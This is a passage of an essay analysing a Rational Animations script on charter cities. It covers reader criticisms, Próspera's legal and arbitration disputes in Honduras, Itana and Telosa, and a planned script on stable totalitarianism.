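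Romer had not given up on the idea at that point. *Honduras Update* (Romer, 2012) contains a letter in which all five members told Lobo that they still believed strongly in the vision and would help once the legal obstacles were gone. So the reader who said Romer no longer supported charter cities was also simplifying, although Romer does seem to have lost interest later.

In a comment on the Rethink Priorities report, a man who said he had signed the 2012 agreement with the government disputed the talk of corruption. He blamed a "comedy of errors" and a plan for a city far too big to finance. He advised Próspera and had a small stake in it, so he had reasons to prefer this account.

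Lutter drew a surprisingly optimistic lesson from both countries: a small budget could achieve a lot. Romer had worked almost alone, and philanthropists had spent less than $10 million on charter cities in 15 years, yet one president had agreed to the idea and another country had passed a law. Lutter may be right, but winning over a president was evidently easier than keeping a project going after the politics changed.

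### Other changes before the video

Wagner made several smaller changes between the stored draft and the final script.

| Subject | Draft, July 2023 | Final script, February 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Reforms that inspire a whole country | Itana might influence Nigeria | Hong Kong influenced mainland China |
| Singapore's output per person | About $73,000 | About $83,000, with life expectancy and literacy added |
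| Growth of Lagos over twenty years | 7 million to 14 million | 8 million to 16 million |
| Nigeria's power supply | About four hours a day | Less than eight hours a day |
| Benefit of Telosa's land tax | Avoids the problems of high rents | Eliminates economic distortions around land use |
| Origin of democracy | "Roman-era" | "Classical-era" |

The switch from Itana to Hong Kong improved the argument most, because it replaced speculation about a town of a few thousand people with something that had happened. The new wording on land tax is also easier to defend, because rents might stay high under such a tax in a city where many people want to live. Unfortunately, few viewers will know what an economic distortion is.

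No public commenter asked for these two changes. They may have come from Writer, the rest of the team or outside reviewers. Wagner told a forum reader that people associated with the Charter Cities Institute had commented on the script. The finished video ends by recommending the institute's website for its research, city histories and podcast interviews. The site has much useful material, but the institute's purpose is to promote charter cities. The script does not mention the institute's part in reviewing it, or the Rethink Priorities report that had shaped much of the criticism.

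## How the video was received and how its examples have fared, 2024 to 2026

The finished video got less attention on the EA Forum than Wagner's draft, with 13 points and four comments against the draft's 24 points and 13 comments, according to his list of posts there. One of the four comments was an automatic summary. Several of his other posts have passed 100 points, so the video's score is low for him. But many forum readers had probably seen the argument seven months earlier, and their votes are a poor guide to what YouTube viewers thought.

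A LessWrong reader said the YouTube comments were nearly all good criticisms of charter cities, and quoted five. The reader agreed with these commenters and chose which ones to quote, so the five comments don't show how many viewers shared their views. One worried that a charter city would have no constitution to restrain corrupt leaders, although in the script every charter city stays under the host country's constitution. Others expected tax havens, company towns or a new form of colonialism. The script doesn't answer one viewer's point that Singapore and South Korea, its two examples of spectacular growth, reformed as whole countries.

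The reader who collected the comments thought the script addressed liberal and libertarian criticisms but ignored those from the left, and that it particularly needed to explain how faster growth would reach ordinary people. Wagner accepted that charter cities are a somewhat libertarian idea, but said he also liked them as places to test new ways of paying for public goods. He mentioned Telosa's land tax and Próspera's interest in crime liability insurance, which covers the harm a person might do to others. He noted that people in the United States usually associate that kind of insurance with left-wing proposals to reduce gun violence. He found many common left-wing critiques shallow, but wanted to understand the best versions of them.

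### Tax havens and lower standards

The main argument on the EA Forum was about taxes. Under the post by Wagner and Writer, a commenter argued that rich people make their money with the help of education, healthcare and research funded by everyone's taxes. If they then move to a low-tax charter city, the country has less to spend on these things, and other places have to cut taxes to compete. Cities could also compete by dropping pollution rules. The commenter expected little of this to happen, but only because charter cities face so many political problems that few would get far enough to do damage.

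Wagner agreed that rich people had sometimes created tax havens that did little for anyone else, and suggested Monaco and the Cayman Islands as possible examples. But he said political leaders had also set out to create lasting growth and sometimes managed it, as in Dubai, South Korea and Guangzhou. He thought organisations like the Charter Cities Institute were trying to encourage the second kind of project. He could imagine agreeing that they needed to do a lot more to prevent tax havens, and admitted he didn't know enough about specific projects to say what mistakes they were making.

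The reply is candid, but a follow-up comment found a problem with the examples. Singapore, Dubai and the zones in Guangdong were not started by foreigners on empty land to try out the regulations that suited them best. The commenter also explained why a new city would tend towards low taxes even if its founders had better intentions. Good institutions depend on people, culture and stability, and a new settlement in a badly governed country has none of these yet. Low taxes are one of the few things it can offer from the start. The host government has reason to agree, because even a small share of a foreign millionaire's income is money it wouldn't otherwise get.

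This objection is stronger than the first because it doesn't depend on anyone being greedy or dishonest. If anything, it overstates the value of low taxes, because a later government can break a promise about taxes as easily as one about courts. Investors in Honduras soon faced a government that tried to break such promises.

The same commenter questioned the script's praise for Próspera's rules, which Wagner says allow modern, eco-friendly buildings that would be illegal in most American cities. Honduras doesn't have American zoning rules, so the example doesn't show Próspera solving a Honduran problem, even though the video is about reducing poverty.

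Wagner thought the video's mention of Romer's complaints about Honduras alluded to the danger of tax havens. Few viewers would have understood the hint, because the passage doesn't mention taxes.

He had a better answer on pollution and other problems that cross borders. There are already almost 200 countries, so agreements on nuclear weapons or the climate have to accommodate many competing interests, and a few charter cities shouldn't make this much harder. Charter cities also lack full sovereignty and have to follow their host country's treaties. This answer works well for anything a treaty covers, but it is less reassuring about local pollution, because under the script's proposal a charter city could write its own business regulations.

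### Rulers, judges and Próspera

On LessWrong, another reader doubted that rulers would ever allow a successful charter city. The reader argued that people in power care more about keeping control of a territory than about improving it, and that they block reforms that would weaken their position. The reader thought only a revolution or a nationwide popular movement could overcome them. Wagner agreed that almost all governments would reject a reform this big almost all of the time, but he thought a few might accept it. He gave the example of Zambia, which he described as friendly to the idea and supportive of a new city called Nkwashi.

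Another reader pointed to the script's line about following the host country's constitution, and argued that the country's supreme court could one day rule that ordinary national laws applied to the city, whatever its founders had agreed. The reader thought only a constitutional amendment would give the city real protection, and couldn't see why enough politicians and voters elsewhere in the country would support one. Wagner does not seem to have replied, and the script does not discuss the risk.

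Much of this had already happened in Honduras. According to Tercera Información's *Honduras* (2026), a history strongly critical of the zones, opponents filed more than 50 legal challenges to the first charter cities law. The Supreme Court struck that law down in October 2012. In December, Congress removed four of the five judges in the court's constitutional chamber, all of whom had opposed the law. A month later it amended the constitution to create a similar system of zones with their own courts, taxes and regulations. Próspera, on the island of Roatán, was the first to open.

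Honduras did pass the constitutional amendment that the LessWrong reader thought unlikely, but it first removed the judges who stood in the way. That gave opponents a good reason to see the zones as illegitimate. In 2022 a new left-wing government revoked the zone law (LatinNews, *Honduras rejoins WB investment dispute panel*, 2026). Another decree that year was meant to remove the zones from the constitution too, but it still needed ratification.

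Wagner tells viewers that Próspera is "currently operating within a special economic zone in Honduras" and has a completely new legal framework. Both statements were true, but Honduras had repealed the law behind that framework about two years before the video came out, and the video does not mention the repeal. This is the script's most serious omission about a current project, and one sentence would have fixed it.

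On 20 September 2024, seven months after the video's release, the Supreme Court ruled the whole zone system unconstitutional. Pineda (2026) writes in *Próspera*, an editorial for the Honduran station Radio Progreso, that the court objected because the zones' autonomy affected essential parts of the country's territorial organisation, justice system and economy. The ruling bears out the second LessWrong reader's warning and goes beyond it, because even a constitutional amendment had not protected the zones.

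The company behind Próspera disputes the ruling. While the case was before the full court, Próspera warned in *Honduran Supreme Court to Decide between Vindicating the Rule of Law* that a decision against the zones would threaten thousands of jobs, hundreds of businesses and more than $150 million in investment. These are the developer's own figures and cover Honduran zones in general. In a later risk notice, Próspera, a city meant to offer safer rules than the rest of the country, listed expropriation, political instability and violence among the dangers that the ruling and the government's decrees had made worse.

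The objection about rulers fits Honduras less well, because President Lobo and his successor, Juan Orlando Hernández, both supported zones of this kind. Most of the early resistance came from judges, lawyers, opposition parties and social movements. The first LessWrong reader thought a charter city would need a popular movement behind it, but the one that formed in Honduras opposed the zones.

### The investors' claim against Honduras

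Próspera's developers can also defend their investment through arbitration. Honduras Próspera and two affiliated companies decided in December 2022 to take Honduras to the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), a World Bank body that handles foreign investors' claims against governments. In their request for arbitration, the companies cite a March 2021 agreement in which Honduras promised legal stability, and Honduras Próspera describes the zone as a "launchpad" for growth in the country.

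The claim was for almost $10.8 billion. On 29 February 2024, eleven days after the video came out, Honduras took steps to leave ICSID, as Reuters' *Honduras moves to exit World Bank arbitration body* (2024) reported. The case continued. Honduras argued that the investors should have gone to its own courts first, but the tribunal found that this would have been futile, according to Wolters Kluwer's *A Local Remedies Pitfall Avoided—for Now*. In ICSID's *Procedural Order No 6* (2026), dated 19 March, the tribunal refused Honduras's request to settle some objections to the tribunal's jurisdiction before the rest of the case, because they were too closely connected with the main dispute.

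The amount at stake is now uncertain. *Honduras’ Bid To Bifurcate $1.6B Island City Arbitration Denied By Tribunal* (Mealey's, 2026) put the claim at $1.6 billion in April. A week later, *Honduras Rejoins ICSID, Deepening Exposure to Multi-Billion Dollar Claims* (IISD, 2026) still gave $10.8 billion. The investors may have lowered the figure when they filed their full written case in October 2025, and other publications may have kept using the old one. Even $1.6 billion is more than ten times the $150 million that Próspera said investors had put into the zones, and the original $10.8 billion is about 70 times as much.

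The forum commenter who wrote about low taxes had already criticised the claim, and found it hard to imagine "anything less altruistic" than foreign investors threatening to bankrupt a poor country. The investors could reply that they spent their money because Honduras had promised not to change the rules. If governments can break such promises without paying compensation, few people will pay to build a charter city. But a large award would come out of the budget of a country whose people the city was supposed to help, most of whom had no say in the promise.

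The arbitration also does part of what Romer wanted a foreign government to do, because a tribunal that can award billions of dollars makes it more expensive to break promises to investors. But investment tribunals usually award compensation, so the case might repay the companies without keeping the city's laws in force. In that case, residents who moved to Próspera for its courts or business rules would still lose them.

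### Próspera under a friendlier government

Honduras changed direction again in 2026. President Nasry Asfura, a conservative, took office in January and signed the ICSID convention on 6 March. The convention came back into force for Honduras on 16 August, according to ICSID (2026). His economic development minister signed an agreement with Próspera on 17 July. Pineda says the agreement recognises the zone as a representative of the country in dealings with international investors, and asks why the government would give this role to a zone that the Supreme Court considers unconstitutional.

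Pineda also objects to Próspera's plans to promote energy, property and data centre projects in places such as Satuyé, in the mainland city of La Ceiba. The editorial describes the area as the territory of the Garífuna, an Afro-Indigenous people, and says nobody consulted them. Pineda opposes Próspera and may be leaving out its side. But the script presents Próspera as affecting only people who choose to live there, and that claim would be much harder to make if Próspera expanded into inhabited areas.

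Other parts of the state have been less friendly than the president. In September, Próspera appointed its own "civil prosecutor". The state's chief attorney, Dagoberto Aspra, considered the appointment contrary to Honduran law and was preparing to act, according to Lopez's *PGR no descarta acudir a tribunales por nombramiento de fiscal en ZEDE* (2026). His office filed a complaint against two people connected with Próspera, which responded by asking for talks, according to El Heraldo's *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR* (2026). The dispute suggests the two sides may disagree about where Honduran criminal law ends and Próspera's own rules begin.

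Próspera has survived and still attracts business. The script lists biotech among the industries that benefit from its laws, and in July 2026 the company agreed to work on biotechnology with a subsidiary of the German firm Merck KGaA. La Prensa's *Próspera firma alianza con empresa alemana y anuncia proyectos de innovación* (2026) describes an agreement to promote projects within the zone. The agreement is some evidence that companies take Próspera's rules seriously, but much weaker evidence for the script's larger claim that such rules can lift people out of poverty.

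Próspera's history also makes it hard to use as an experiment, because supporters can blame any struggles on years of legal uncertainty and critics can credit any success to low taxes. Wagner hoped that charter cities would show the rest of the world which new laws work, but they can only do that if their laws stay the same for a long time.

### Itana and Telosa

Nigerians lead Itana and want it to help Nigeria, so the charge of colonialism is weaker than it is for Próspera. The forum commenter thought Itana looked more interesting for this reason, but after a quick look concluded that generous tax exemptions were the real attraction there too. A fair test would be whether Itana has provided the steadier electricity and faster visas its developers hoped for, and whether companies would still come if they had to pay ordinary Nigerian taxes.

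Telosa is Wagner's best reply to people who think charter cities only serve the rich, because its land tax is meant to pay for public services. But a land tax raises very little until people want to live in a place, so somebody else has to pay for the first roads and pipes. Wagner also says in the script that a whole new city might seem drastic in the United States, where he says nobody has built a large one in the last hundred years. He defends the idea by pointing to fast-growing cities in Latin America, Africa and Asia, but that doesn't help an American project like Telosa.

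### The planned script on stable totalitarianism

In the February 2024 discussion about pollution and global agreements, Wagner mentioned that Rational Animations was drafting a script on the risks of stable totalitarianism. 80,000 Hours' *Stable totalitarianism* calls this an "emerging challenge", one that might be extremely pressing but that researchers don't yet understand well. The article points out that even short-lived totalitarian regimes do terrible harm. The Khmer Rouge murdered about a quarter of Cambodia's population in four years. A worldwide regime that lasted indefinitely would be far worse, and nobody could escape it by moving abroad.

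Wagner wanted the video to spend time on a trade-off. Countries need to cooperate closely to control nuclear weapons, limit climate change and perhaps manage AI. A more unified world government would make this easier, but it would also leave fewer independent countries to resist if a repressive group took control. Wagner thought that "blindly decentralizing stuff" was a bad answer because it would make cooperation harder. He preferred approaches such as changing cultural norms or differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones.

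Although charter cities govern themselves, they would offer little protection from a totalitarian host government because they lack full sovereignty. Wagner had just cited this limit to argue that they wouldn't get in the way of global agreements.

On 11 March 2024, Wagner published *Wild animal welfare? Stable totalitarianism?* (Wagner, 2024) on the EA Forum. He had created twenty prediction markets on Manifold about causes that effective altruists might take up in future. Each market asks whether a cause will receive at least $10 million from effective altruist funders between November 2023 and the end of 2029. He chose that amount because it would probably mean people had moved beyond early research and were building organisations. He hoped a high price on a neglected cause would encourage somebody to start a project.

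The markets forecast what funders will do, which is easier to check than whether a cause deserves the money. Wagner also had to decide who counts as an effective altruist funder, and he admitted that the boundary was fuzzy. Peter Thiel's money, for example, does not count, although Tercera Información names him as a leading figure among Próspera's backers. In the comments, Wagner said it would be a big deal to him if work on stable totalitarianism received as much support as progress studies, the study of what causes scientific and economic progress.

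The post got 48 points, more than three times as many as the charter cities video. In the Manifold market *Which three cause areas will get the most EA funding before 2030?*, traders gave charter cities less than a 10% chance of being in the top three, and preventing stable totalitarianism a higher chance. They may be right about what funders will prioritize, but their odds aren't evidence of which idea would do more good.

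It is unclear whether the totalitarianism script ever became a video. Wagner never announced one on the forum or said that he was writing the draft himself. The closest match is the channel's December 2025 video on AI and global control, whose writer is unknown.
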